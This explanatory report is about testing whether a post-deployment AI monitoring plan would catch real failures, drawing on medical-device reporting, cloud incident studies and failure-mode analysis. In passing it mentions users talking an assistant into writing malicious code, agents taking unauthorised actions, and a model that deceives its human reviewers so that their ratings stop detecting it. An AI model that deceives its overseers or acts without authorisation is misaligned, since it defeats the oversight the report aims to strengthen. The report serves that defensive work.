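# Testing an AI monitoring plan before launch: would it catch real failures?

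## What a monitoring plan is and what counts as catching a failure

A post-deployment monitoring plan is a written description of how the developer or operator of an AI system will detect failures, misuse and harm once people are using it. Developers test AI systems before release, but mostly in controlled settings, and a system can behave differently with real users and data. Many models also give different answers to the same input at different times. Monitoring is meant to catch problems that earlier tests missed, and some laws require a plan for it.

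A monitoring plan lists what the operator will measure, how and by whom, what result triggers an alarm, and what happens next. One entry in a hospital's plan might have a data engineer calculate every Monday what share of the previous week's scans the model marked as suspicious. If the share is below 8% or above 12%, the engineer tells the head of radiology, who has two radiologists reread a sample the same day. A full plan has many such entries, and someone at a laboratory, company or regulator has to judge before launch, without any record of live use, whether they would work.

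Two hypothetical systems illustrate the problem. The first is a diagnostic model that reads 200 medical scans a day and flags any that look suspicious. It produces little data, and a single error can delay a patient's treatment. The second is a public chat assistant that has one million conversations a day, so its staff could never read more than a small fraction of them.

### Six kinds of monitoring

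In March 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4), which gives a broad overview of what a monitoring plan may need to contain. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) count any measurement of a system in at least partial working use as monitoring, and they sort monitoring into six categories. The failures in the right-hand column are invented.

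| Category | Question | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | A hospital replaces its scanner, and the diagnostic model starts to miss disease it used to find. |
| Operational | Does the service stay up and consistent? | Scans sit in a stalled queue and reach the diagnostic model six hours late. |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and are its outputs good? | Radiologists stop checking the scans that the model calls clear, and its errors go straight into patients' records. |
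| Security | Is the system secure against attack and misuse? | Users share a form of words that gets the chat assistant to write malicious code. |
| Compliance | Does the system keep to laws, standards and policies? | The chat assistant's operator keeps conversations for longer than its privacy policy allows. |
| Large-scale impacts | What does the system do to people's lives more widely? | The chat assistant gives slightly worse health advice in one language, to many thousands of people. |

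The categories overlap, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge. For example, the scanner failure does more damage if the radiologists have also stopped checking. A reviewer can still use the list to find categories that a plan doesn't cover, since a plan with twenty measures of server speed may have none of how people use the outputs.

Some rows are also harder to fill than others. The practitioners whom Rao and colleagues consulted mostly knew what they wanted to measure about functionality and asked how to do it. They were less sure what to look for on compliance. Large-scale impacts are harder still, because a harm spread thinly over thousands of people may not be visible in any single conversation.

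### No agreed yardstick

Rao and colleagues drafted their categories from an initial set of 23 papers and then held three online workshops in April and May 2025. The workshops drew 33 federal staff, 26 outside specialists and 157 participants from the NIST AI Consortium (216 in all, although the document also gives a total of over 250). Two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks by category and by type of difficulty, and the team did the same with passages from the literature, which had grown to 87 papers. The team did not record the workshops, so the quotations come from notes. This method is a good way to find out what practitioners struggle with, but it could not measure how well anyone's monitoring works.

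Participants described "a lack of standards to monitor post-deployment monitoring against", meaning that an organisation can write a plan but has no standard to judge it by. Others said it was often unclear what to monitor or what to do after finding an anomaly.

More recent work suggests that the gap remained in late 2026. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources, 78 of which presented a monitoring method or tool. It found no formal evaluation for 45 of the 78, offline or controlled tests for another 24, and an evaluation in live use for only nine. Most of the 45 were websites of monitoring products, so the count mainly reflects what vendors publish. Some vendors may have tested their products privately, but buyers can judge only by the published evidence.

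Developers' own policies do not fill the gap. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) reviewed the published safety frameworks of eleven AI companies. The frameworks differed greatly in scope and detail, and about half described a dedicated process for responding to incidents. Sidhu and colleagues propose that each organisation write down how many false alarms and how many misses it will tolerate, and set a target for how quickly it detects an incident. A reviewer could test a plan against such figures, but the paper leaves each organisation to choose its own.

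*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by NIST and the US security agencies NSA and CISA, includes validating the monitors themselves among its ten voluntary practices. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents, and it may also apply to those that deploy them. In November 2026, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed monitoring and evidence collection among its future work.

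### Failures, incidents and alerts

A failure is any behaviour or use of the system that the plan is meant to detect, whether or not anyone has been harmed. An incident is a failure that has caused harm or come close to it. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the OECD's definition of an AI incident and the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident are based on harm that has happened, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also includes near harm. A definition that doesn't require harm is better for testing a plan, because good monitoring catches failures before they hurt anybody, and a count of realised harm would leave those catches out.

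Coverage is the share of the system's activity, or of the listed failure types, that reaches at least one monitor. Suppose the chat assistant's only monitor is a safety classifier (a second model that screens conversations) that runs only on English text. If 30% of conversations are in other languages, coverage is 70%, and tuning the classifier will not raise it because the classifier still won't run on those conversations.

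Suppose 100 of the assistant's million daily conversations contain a failure, and the monitors raise an alert on 80 of them. The detection rate, which engineers also call sensitivity or recall, is 80%, and the miss rate is 20%. Suppose the monitors also raise an alert on one in every thousand harmless conversations. This false alarm rate of 0.1% produces about 1,000 false alerts a day, so reviewers receive about 1,080 alerts, of which 80 are real. Alert precision, the share of alerts that point to a real failure, is about 7%. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 80% detection rate and the 0.1% false alarm rate even though more than nine in ten alerts are false.

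Time to detection is the time from the start of a failure until the people responsible recognise it. An alert that nobody has read does not count as detection. If detection takes 30 days, the diagnostic model will have read 6,000 scans and the chat assistant will have held 30 million conversations by then.

### The detection chain

An alert alone does not amount to catching a failure. Four things have to happen, in order: the system's logs record the failure, a monitor flags it, a person recognises it for what it is, and someone acts in time to limit the harm. This is the detection chain, and the probability of getting to the end of it is a product:

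P(caught) = P(recorded) × P(flagged, given recorded) × P(recognised, given flagged) × P(acted on in time, given recognised)

Each factor after the first is a conditional probability, so it applies only to failures for which the previous step succeeded. Values of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9 each look respectable, but their product is 0.4536, so a plan with these values catches about 45% of failures. The table shows what happens to 1,000 failures at each step.

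| Step | Probability | Lost at this step | Still in the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The logs record it | 0.9 | 100 | 900 |
| A monitor flags it | 0.8 | 180 | 720 |
| A person recognises it | 0.7 | 216 | 504 |
| Someone acts in time | 0.9 | 50 | 454 |

Three percentages here could each be called "the detection rate". A test of the monitor on recorded failures gives 80%. The actual detection rate, the share of all failures that raise an alert, is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. The share that somebody deals with in time is 45%. A reviewer who sees a single figure in a plan should ask which of these it is.

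The product also shows where improvements would help most. Replacing the 80% monitor with a perfect one would let this plan catch only 57% of failures, because the other steps would still miss some. Keeping the same monitor but raising human recognition from 0.7 to 0.95 would bring the total to 62%. A plan's overall catch rate can't exceed the success rate of its weakest step. For a plan with four equally reliable steps to catch 90% of failures, each step must work more than 97% of the time.

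The weak steps in a monitoring plan may well be the human ones. Naveed and colleagues divide monitoring into six stages: defining what to measure, observing, detecting, notifying, analysing and responding. In the systems they reviewed, software does most of the detecting and alerting, while people still do much of the investigating. Yet the published evaluations report a good deal about technical detection and little about how monitoring affects the people who work with it.

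Each type of failure needs its own numbers in the chain, because an average can hide a type that the plan almost never catches. A plan that catches 90% of one failure type and 2% of another, equally common type averages 46%, almost the same as the plan above. The formula also covers only one route to catching a failure, and most systems have more than one. If user complaints independently led to a timely response for 10% of failures, the total would rise from 45% to about 51%. The actual gain would probably be smaller, because a failure too subtle for the monitor is often too subtle for the user as well.

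### Why live data cannot show the miss rate

The log from the first few months after launch can provide some of these probabilities, but not the detection rate. Staff who investigate every alert learn the alert precision directly. Calculating the detection rate requires the total number of failures, including those that monitoring missed, which aren't in the list of alerts. Suppose the chat assistant's team confirms 45 failures in a month. The plan detects 90% of failures if 50 took place but only 10% if 450 did, and the team sees the same 45 entries in both cases. A month without any alerts is also ambiguous, since either a healthy system or a broken monitor can produce one.

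*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) formally defines a set of monitors as blind to a failure if every reading stays within its normal range while the system is failing. Those monitors will never detect the failure. It comes to light only when someone adds a monitor or reads the outputs directly, or when the harm becomes visible some other way. Sometimes the necessary signal exists, but nobody has set up a monitor for it. In other cases, nothing in the available data distinguishes the failing system from a healthy one, and only a new kind of measurement would help. Bajaj classed 53% of 36 verifiable public incidents as silent in this sense. The sample is small and contains only failures that somebody eventually found, so it cannot show how many failures occurred in total.

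Checking the system's outputs against the right answers requires a label, meaning the correct answer, for each case, and labels are scarce after launch. Naveed and colleagues found that they often arrive late or never, or disappear because someone has already intervened. For the diagnostic model, the label may be a biopsy result that arrives months after the scan. A patient whose scan the model wrongly called clear may never have a biopsy, so the cases the model misses may be the ones that never get labels.

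People can also read a random sample of the conversations that raised no alert. This works for common failures but is slow to find rare ones. In the earlier example, the monitors missed 20 failures among roughly a million conversations, or one in 50,000. Reviewers who read 1,000 unflagged conversations a day would have about a 2% chance each day of finding at least one of these failures, and would take 50 days on average to find the first.

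Testers can avoid this problem by using failures they already know about, because they then know the total number. If a tester places 50 known failures in the system and the monitors raise alerts on 36, the detection rate for failures of that kind is about 72%. An injected fault is one that a tester puts into the system or its data on purpose. Replay means running the plan on the records of a past incident to see whether, and when, it would have raised an alarm. A tester can also simulate a data shift, which is a change after launch in the inputs, in the users or patients, or in the relation between inputs and correct answers. The hospital's new scanner is an example. All of these tests also need a negative control, which is a harmless change that should not set off an alarm. Without one, a monitor that raises an alert at everything would get a perfect score.

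## How often failures are caught in medical devices and software services

Little published evidence shows how well AI monitoring works in live use, so a reviewer's first estimates have to come from other fields. Medical researchers have sometimes counted failures themselves, by surveying hospitals or searching patient records, and then worked out what share had been reported to the people responsible for safety. Large cloud companies keep detailed records of the incidents they know about, including who or what noticed each one first.

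Much of the safety monitoring of drugs and medical devices relies on passive reporting, in which the regulator waits for a doctor, patient, hospital or manufacturer to report a problem. A problem gets reported only if someone notices it, connects it with the product, knows where to report it and takes the time to do so. A feedback button in a chat assistant also relies on passive reporting, as does telling radiologists to report the model's mistakes.

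### Reports of device and drug problems

In the mid-1980s, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, traced device problems from hospitals to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. GAO's *Medical Devices* (1986), an early and unusually thorough study, found that 99% of the problems never reached the FDA.

*Medical Devices* (Chelimsky, 1987), testimony to a House subcommittee, describes how auditors traced reports of device problems. They asked staff at a nationally representative sample of hospitals about significant problems in 1984 with ten types of device, such as infusion pumps and replacement heart valves. They then contacted each organisation the hospital had notified, and followed each report until it reached the FDA or stopped. From the survey, they estimated that there were 1,175 problems, give or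 take 115, across all hospitals of the kind sampled. Hospitals told anyone outside about only 593, roughly half. Manufacturers had 12% in their central files, and the FDA had less than 1%.

Many reports got lost in ordinary office routine. Hospital staff made 83% of their outside reports orally, and 54% of the reports in the manufacturers' channel went only to a regional office. More than half of the staff didn't know they could report to the FDA. Staff were less likely to report a problem outside the hospital if it had injured a patient, and the one problem associated with a death went unreported. A warranty or service contract nearly doubled the reporting rate, which suggests that many hospitals contacted the manufacturer mainly to get a device repaired.

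The denominator includes only problems that hospital staff noticed, remembered and thought significant. The share of all failures that reached the FDA was probably even lower, since this count leaves out any that nobody noticed. However, GAO deliberately chose devices that experts considered troublesome, and nearly all the problems occurred before December 1984, when a rule began requiring manufacturers to report serious ones.

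GAO's *Medical Devices* (1989) found that only about 25% of the manufacturers that the FDA expected to report under the rule did so in any given year. The FDA received almost four times as many reports from manufacturers in fiscal years 1991 to 1994 as in the previous four years. But GAO's *Medical Device Reporting* concluded that the FDA did not systematically act on them, so the system still gave no early warning.

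Under-reporting has continued since then. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pooled surveys of health professionals and found that about 45% had come across an adverse event involving a device, while about 17% had ever reported one. The results varied widely between surveys. These percentages count people instead of events, so they don't give a detection rate.

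The evidence on drugs is broader. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. In each, researchers searched intensively for adverse reactions and checked how many had also reached a reporting system. The median share that went unreported was 94%, and the middle half of the studies fell between 82% and 98%, so passive reporting typically caught about 6% of the reactions researchers could find. Serious reactions were not always reported more often. In five general-practice studies, the median share unreported was 80% for serious reactions and 95% for all reactions, but in five hospital studies the median for serious reactions was also 95%.

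These rates are per case, and a lasting fault produces many cases. If each case has the same independent chance r of producing a report, the chance of at least one report after n cases is

P(at least one report) = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If doctors report 6% of cases, the chance of at least one report is 27% after five cases and 95% after fifty. If they report 1%, the chance after fifty cases is only about 40%. A regulator can learn of a common problem even though doctors report few cases, provided someone recognises what the first reports mean.

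The assumption of equal chances is optimistic, however. Barrow, Waller and Wise (2006), in *Comparison of hospital episodes with 'drug-induced' disorders*, compared reports to the UK's Yellow Card scheme with hospital records for 20 types of drug reaction. Depending on the type, the number of reports ranged from 0% to 130% of the number of hospital episodes. If doctors never report a type of reaction, more cases of it won't help the scheme detect it. The 130% figure also means that the hospital records must have been incomplete, so even a second source can miss cases.

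Reports that do get through may be late. In the US, manufacturers generally have 30 days after learning of a device problem to report it. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* (2025) summarises an analysis of 4.4 million manufacturer reports that the FDA received between September 2019 and December 2022. Manufacturers sent 71% of them on time and 13.6% late, and most of the late ones took more than 180 days. The remaining 15.5% had missing or invalid dates. BMJ Group's headline figure of over 1.2 million reports that missed the deadline includes these, although some may have been on time. Without them, 16% of reports were late.

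The share of late reports excludes failures that nobody reported, and delay is counted only from when the manufacturer says it heard of the event. Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports. Among reports on high-risk devices, 22.4% were late, compared with 6.9% for low-risk devices.

### Reports about AI devices

The FDA collects device reports in a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 823 AI devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023, an average of just over one report per device in up to 14 years.

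A few products received most of the reports. A system that identifies microbes accounts for 319 and a blood glucose monitor for 275. Babic and colleagues write that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the events, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. This seems inconsistent with their own breakdown by product code, where the four codes with the most reports account for 776 of the 943, or 82%. By either count, most AI devices have few reports or none.

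A small number of reports in MAUDE doesn't establish a low failure rate, because the database doesn't record how often hospitals use each device. The 275 reports on the glucose monitor could reflect wide use or a manufacturer that reports problems conscientiously as easily as a poor product. Many of those reports describe mistakes by users, such as testing with an expired cartridge. A platform that relays patients' heart-rate alarms to hospital staff has only two reports, but in both cases it failed to send emergency alerts to the right people.

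The reports also lack details that an investigator would need. The location of the event is missing from all 943 reports, and the date is missing from 32%. Location is also missing from 90% of reports on devices in general, so the gap is mostly a weakness of the database. But it matters more for AI because a model's accuracy can differ between hospitals. If the hypothetical diagnostic model began to miss disease at every hospital with a certain new scanner, reports without a location would not reveal the pattern.

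Other failures never produce a report. Babic and colleagues give the example of a triage tool that physicians find useless and ignore, which nobody would think to report as a malfunction. They also describe a device that gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease that only 30 of them have. No single prediction is clearly wrong, because an 80% chance leaves room for a healthy patient. The error appears only when someone compares all 100 predictions with the outcomes, and a reporting system built on individual cases gives nobody a reason to do that.

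Devices that consist only of software rarely appear in MAUDE. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* found 215 reports on them from 2015 to 2019, when the database received 5.1 million reports on all devices. Without figures on use, we cannot tell how much of this gap comes from better products and how much from failures that nobody saw or reported.

Recalls are a partial check on reporting, since a recall shows that a device had a problem whether or not anyone filed a report. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by the end of August 2024. Recalls affected 43 of them (4.8%), a median of 458 days after authorisation. The researchers searched for these 43 devices in MAUDE and in the safety notices on regulators' websites in 18 European countries.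 MAUDE had entries for only 14, and 22 had no entry in either source.

The one-third figure may overstate how often MAUDE gives early warning, because Ren and colleagues counted reports from any date up to August 2024, including any that followed the recall. But they may also have missed some reports, because they matched records by device and manufacturer names. GAO's older *Examination of Selected Medical Device Recall Cases* similarly found that almost half of the recalls in the most serious class had no associated device report.

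The 458 days are counted from authorisation, but some faults may have appeared later, for example after an update. If the diagnostic model had been faulty from the first day, it would have read 91,600 scans in that time.

### Active surveillance

In active surveillance, investigators collect outcomes for every patient or a defined sample, and look for problems without waiting for someone to report them. Resnic, Majithia and colleagues (2017), in *Registry-Based Prospective, Active Surveillance of Medical-Device Safety*, tested this on the Mynx, a device that closes the hole in an artery after a heart procedure. They used a national registry to which hospitals already submitted data on these procedures.

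*Impact of early surveillance on safety signal identification* (Majithia, Matheny and colleagues, 2020) describes the study's software in more detail. Every three months, the software paired each patient who had received a Mynx with a similar patient who had received another closure device, using 15 variables such as age, diabetes and the urgency of the procedure. It then compared the two groups' complication rates and issued an alert if the confidence interval around the difference, corrected for the repeated checks, excluded zero.

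Resnic and colleagues analysed 73,124 patients who received the Mynx closure device. Of these, 1.2% had a vascular complication such as bleeding, compared with 0.8% of matched patients (relative risk 1.59, 95% confidence interval 1.42 to 1.78). The first alerts came within 12 months of monitoring, and a later sample of 48,992 patients confirmed all of them. A physician could hardly have noticed the problem, because every closure device has such complications and the Mynx added only about four per thousand patients. Passive reporting is poorly suited to this kind of failure because each case looks like an ordinary complication.

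Majithia and colleagues reran the analysis on data that began 18 months earlier, and the alert came 12 months sooner. Hospitals implanted another 24,949 of the devices in those 12 months. In the larger dataset, the complication rate was 1.20% with this device and 0.73% with other closure devices, so the delay corresponds to about 117 extra complications. Majithia and colleagues suggest that a recall at the first alert might have prevented 952 to 1,035 complications. That seems too high if the patients would have received another closure device instead, because the same difference in rates across all 109,857 patients in the study comes to only about 516.

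The study shows that active surveillance can find a real problem of this size, but it does not give a detection rate because it covers only one device, which investigators already suspected. It also depended on a registry that captured about 90% of the relevant procedures and recorded outcomes before patients left hospital. For the diagnostic model, the equivalent outcomes would be biopsy results, which arrive slowly and are incomplete.

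Reviewers can also examine an AI system's outputs directly. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) describes a study of a language model in 16 Kenyan clinics, where reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 patient encounters (7.8%). Of those 115 recommendations, 67 appeared in the final documentation, so clinicians kept out at most 48. The reviewers could calculate a rate because they knew how many encounters they had examined, which MAUDE does not allow. However, this rate measures bad advice rather than patient outcomes, and a later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in how often treatment failed within 14 days.

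### Incidents in cloud services

Cloud services have far more automatic monitoring than hospitals do, and their detection rates look much better. *Detection Is Better Than Cure* (Ganatra, Parayil and colleagues, 2023) examined incidents from 306 Microsoft services in 2022. Monitors detected 96.7% of the incidents. Customers and engineers reported most of the rest, and the source of detection was unknown for some.

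The 96.7% figure is a share of the incidents in Microsoft's own database, which omits failures that neither a monitor nor a person noticed, so it is not a detection rate. The database also includes low-priority tickets that monitors open automatically, and in some services engineers never investigate a large share of these. Suppose monitors open 967 of 1,000 tickets and people open the other 33. If 900 of the automatic tickets are trivial and the remaining 100 tickets are all serious, the monitors found only 67 of the 100 serious incidents. Engineers can avoid both problems by injecting known faults into cloud software.

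*How to Fight Production Incidents* (Ghosh, Shetty and colleagues, 2022) concluded that many serious incidents last a long time because existing practices fail to detect and mitigate them quickly. The study covered 152 high-severity incidents in Microsoft Teams, all with a complete written review. This selection excludes trivial tickets, but it also makes the sample unrepresentative of incidents in general.

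Ganatra and colleagues also studied why monitors miss incidents, using 579 repairs to monitoring that Microsoft's engineers had completed after incidents with a written review. They counted an incident as missed if no monitor had caught its early symptoms, even if a monitor raised an alert after significant damage. People classified about a third of the repairs by hand. A language model classified the rest, and people checked its labels.

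| Why monitoring missed the incident | Share of repairs | Share of these incidents that led to an outage |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor or alert for the situation | 40% | 26% |
| The necessary signal was missing or unsuitable | 18% | 20% |
| The alert logic was wrong, for example a threshold was too high | 13% | 41% |
| An existing monitor did not cover the case | 10% | 35% |
| Instructions for engineers were missing or poor | 6% | 43% |
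| The monitor had a bug | 6% | 27% |

The remaining 6% were unrelated to monitoring. The first two rows make up well over half of the repairs, and in both cases the service had nothing in place that could have raised the right alert. A reviewer could find many such gaps in a written plan by asking which monitor would respond to each failure. Errors in the alert logic were less common but more often led to an outage, and they are harder to spot in a written plan.

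The row on instructions covers the steps in detection that people carry out. Ganatra and colleagues found many cases in which a monitor raised a low-severity alert before an outage, but the on-call engineer had no guide to what the alert meant and did not resolve the problem. A test that counted only alerts would have scored these cases as successes.

Incidents reported by customers took on average 10.7 times as long to detect as those reported by monitors, and 3.75 times as long to mitigate. Monitors may catch the easier incidents, so they would not necessarily have found the customer-reported ones ten times faster. Still, a plan that relies on complaints to catch what its monitors miss may detect those failures much later.

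### When the monitor sees a healthy service

A gray failure is a fault that affects a service's users but that its monitor does not detect. Suppose the chat assistant's monitor sends a short test question every minute and checks that an answer arrives within two seconds. A software update then cuts off every answer after 300 words. The test answers are short, so every check succeeds, while people who ask for a long document receive only part of it. The operator's dashboard shows no fault until enough users complain.

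This is what Bajaj calls blindness, but here users can see the problem. A possible remedy is therefore for the operator to measure what users receive, such as the share of answers that end mid-sentence, as well as whether the server responds. The relay for heart-rate alarms in MAUDE shows how dangerous this blindness can be. If the platform stops passing on emergency alerts, hospital staff see the same thing they would see on a night with no emergencies.

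AI systems are especially prone to this because they can return a wrong answer as quickly and smoothly as a right one. Ganatra and colleagues found that repairs to the group of services that run machine-learning models consisted only of better documentation and new monitors, which checked capacity and connections to other services. Such standard monitors are necessary, but they would not reveal that a model had started to give bad medical advice.

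### Starting estimates for an AI monitoring plan

These figures come from medical devices and software services, not from AI monitoring plans. A reviewer can write them down as first estimates of a plan's detection rate before seeing any test results, then ask the team behind the plan for evidence that it does better.

If a plan relies on people to report individual cases, a reasonable starting estimate for the reporting rate is the 6% found in the drug studies, with a range from the GAO survey's 1% to about 18%. Suppose the hospital's new scanner causes the diagnostic model to miss two cancers a week that it used to find. The table shows how long the first report would take on average.

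| Share of missed cancers that someone reports | Missed cancers before the first report, on average | Weeks | Scans read by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 50 | 70,000 |
| 6% | 17 | 8 | 12,000 |
| 18% | 6 | 3 | 4,000 |

The real delay would be longer because someone has to discover that the patient has cancer before anyone can report the model's mistake, and a single report may look like an isolated error. If a plan's only safeguard against this failure is an instruction to radiologists, its writers would need a good reason to assume the bottom row applies.

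A low reporting rate matters less for the chat assistant because it has so many users. A fault that affects one conversation in 10,000 affects 100 a day, so even a 1% reporting rate produces about one complaint a day. But that complaint might be one among 2,000 on other subjects. The FDA's experience in the 1990s suggests that more reports don't help much unless someone has the time and the duty to look for patterns in them.

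For automatic monitors, Microsoft's 96.7% is a poor starting point because it describes recorded incidents at one company with a large monitoring operation. The reasons for the misses apply more widely. Without evidence to the contrary, a reviewer can assume that the most likely cause of a miss is the lack of a suitable monitor. It is also prudent to assume that a failure only users notice will take about ten times as long to detect as one with its own monitor. If the plan promises detection within a day, the reviewer could allow ten days for such a failure.

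AI monitoring has some advantages. The operator of a chat assistant can store every conversation and search them later, whereas the hospitals in the GAO survey often reported problems by telephone or in conversation. If the operator keeps and reads these records, its plan could do much better than 6%. The operator loses this advantage when a privacy rule prevents storage, or when a wrong answer can't be distinguished from a right one without a label.

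Medicine's experience with passive reporting applies least well to misuse. A patient with a bad drug reaction wants it to stop, but a user who has talked the assistant into writing malicious code has no reason to report it. Victims may never learn that an AI system was involved. The starting estimate for user reports of misuse should therefore be close to zero.

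## Listing the failures and checking that each would leave a signal

The first test of a monitoring plan needs only documents, so a reviewer can carry it out before anyone has built the monitors. It is well suited to finding the most common cause of missed incidents in the Microsoft study, the lack of a suitable monitor. The test has three steps:

1. List the ways the system could fail and the ways people could misuse it, with the most severe first.
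2. For each one, name the signal it would leave, the log that holds the signal, the monitor that reads the log, the threshold for an alert, and the owner, meaning the person who must respond.
3. Mark each row where an entry is missing or where the entries don't fit together.

### Making the list

Engineers in many industries make such lists with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a method the US military set out in a 1949 procedure. A team of people with different jobs maps how the system works, then asks how each step could go wrong, what would cause the failure, and what its effects would be. A failure mode is one way a step can go wrong. If the chat assistant looks up recent web pages, one failure mode is that its search index stops updating, and the effect is that users get outdated answers.

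The list should start from possible failures, not from the existing monitors. *Application of failure mode and effects analysis* describes a radiotherapy centre that used FMEA to check a new programme of machine tests before introducing it. The team listed faults the machine could have. Earlier analyses had listed the standard tests instead, and that approach cannot reveal a fault that no test covers. If the chat assistant's team made one row for each of its 20 monitors, every row would have a monitor and the check would find no gaps.

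Even a careful team leaves failures out. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) compared two hospital teams' lists of possible failures in the use of two antibiotics with three years of incident reports from the same hospitals. Nine of the 22 relevant reports described failures that the teams had not listed. Seven of those nine concerned omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure. The numbers are small, but hospital reporting systems record only a fraction of incidents, so the teams may have missed other failures.

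Staff can fill some of these gaps. *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops* (Kornek, Lotter and colleagues, 2024) describes a radiotherapy department where staff had a simple way to report problems against an existing list of 23 failure modes. Over 15 months, their reports led the department to add 16 more. The new failure modes had risk scores similar to the old ones, so the original team had missed more than trivial cases. Staff never reported 12 of the original 23, either because those failures are rare or because nobody noticed them.

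A reviewer can therefore ask whether the list draws on incident databases and staff interviews as well as on a hazard analysis such as FMEA. For the chat assistant, the interviews can include the support staff who read complaints about earlier versions. Catalogues of known attacks can supply the rows on misuse. Language models can help write a first draft of the list, but the review *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) warns that they score risks inconsistently and that people need to check the output.

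Incident databases are useful for finding types of failure, but, like the FDA's device reports, they are not useful for estimating how common each type is. For this reason, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) uses incident reports only to classify causes.

Pan and colleagues also sort AI failures into four levels, which can help a team whose list contains only wrong answers. A component can fail, for example when a model makes a false statement. An AI agent can carry out a task badly, for example by retrying a step without limit or relying on an outdated note in its memory. An agent can also take actions that nobody authorised. A group of agents can fail together, for example when one leaves a critical fact out of the summary it passes to the next.

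Listing and checking failures takes time. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* reports that hospital staff proposed 19 processes for analysis over six months, completed eight, and dropped seven because the participants had no time. A team that can't analyse everything should at least complete the rows for its most severe failures.

### Tracing each failure to an alert

*Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) ranks failures of AI systems on four levels adapted from a US military safety standard: catastrophic, critical, marginal and negligible. In this scheme, a person must look into every catastrophic or critical failure, while staff only sample the marginal ones. The table applies these levels to six rows from an invented plan for the chat assistant.

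| Failure | Severity | Signal | Log | Monitor and threshold | Owner | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant gives no crisis number to a user who mentions suicide | Catastrophic | A mention of suicide, and no number in the answer | Conversations | None | None | Nobody has installed a monitor |
| It writes malicious code | Critical | Harmful code in the answer | Conversations | Safety classifier, alert at scores above 0.9 | Misuse team | The classifier runs only on English text |
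| It reveals someone's private data | Critical | A home address that the user did not supply | Conversations, kept for 12 hours | Search once a day, alert at any match | Privacy officer | Half the conversations are gone before the search |
| It gives worse health advice in one language | Critical | Fewer correct answers in that language | None, because nobody grades the answers | None | None | No available signal |
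| Its search index stops updating | Marginal | The newest page in the index is old | Search service | Hourly check, alert after 24 hours | None | The alert goes to nobody |
| An update cuts its answers short | Marginal | More answers end mid-sentence | Conversations | Hourly count, alert above 1% | Engineer on call | None |

Some of these gaps are empty cells, which a reviewer can spot easily. The gap in the private data row is harder to spot because every cell is filled. A reviewer would find it only by comparing how long conversations stay in the log with how often the search runs. Reviewers therefore need to read across each row and check whether the monitor could get the signal in time.

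The monitor also has to look at the right amount of data. Boston and colleagues distinguish monitors that examine a single run of a system from those that compare many runs and those that check whether the system's parts are connected properly. The safety classifier can recognise malicious code in one conversation. But worse health advice in one language shows up only in a comparison between languages, so a monitor that reads one conversation at a time would probably miss it.

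Some failures leave signals in several logs that belong to different teams. *AI Observability for Large Language Model Systems* (2026) found no system that connects a model's own confidence with faults in the servers that run it. If the search index stops updating, the search team sees an old date and the product team sees more complaints about wrong answers, but both teams could miss the connection. One owner for that row, with access to both logs, would help.

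One general measure of quality is unlikely to detect every failure on the list. Bajaj cites Pandey's study of AI agents in live use, in which no standard metric detected more than two of seven failure modes. In one case, the variety of the system's outputs fell by a factor of 6.5 while accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88, so a dashboard showing only accuracy would have looked normal.

### Failures that the monitors cannot see

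The rows on suicide and on health advice both lack a monitor, but they need different remedies. Bajaj's formal definition of blindness makes the difference precise. Let M = {M₁, …, Mₙ} be the set of monitors in use, each of which has a normal range of readings when the system is healthy. For a system in state s, define

δ(s, M) = 1 if at least one reading Mᵢ(s) is outside its normal range, and δ(s, M) = 0 otherwise.

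A failure is invisible to the monitors if the system is failing and δ(s, M) = 0. Let M* be the set of all measurements the operator could make from the signals the system already produces. The blindness is incidental if δ(s, M*) = 1, which means a suitable monitor is possible but missing. It is structural if δ(s, M*) = 0.

The suicide row is a case of incidental blindness. The conversation log already holds the user's message and the answer, and an engineer could write a monitor that compares them. Bajaj considers most of the drift, integration and evaluation failures among the paper's incidents to be incidental too. This is encouraging for a test on paper, because engineers can often fix such failures of detection with a monitor they already know how to build.

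The health-advice row is structural because the logs don't record whether an answer was right. The operator would need a new measurement, such as a weekly sample of answers in each language, graded by doctors. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives a more extreme example, a model that learns to deceive the people who review its outputs. A plan cannot use the reviewers' ratings as the signal for that failure, because reviewers who have been deceived will give good ratings.

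The boundary between the two kinds depends on what counts as an available signal. Bajaj classes a bug in a widely used training library as structural because someone found it only by comparing the code with a published specification. But the same paper lists an audit of the numbers inside the calculation as another way to find it, which suggests a monitor was possible. When a team writes "no available signal" for a failure, the reviewer should ask what the team has tried.

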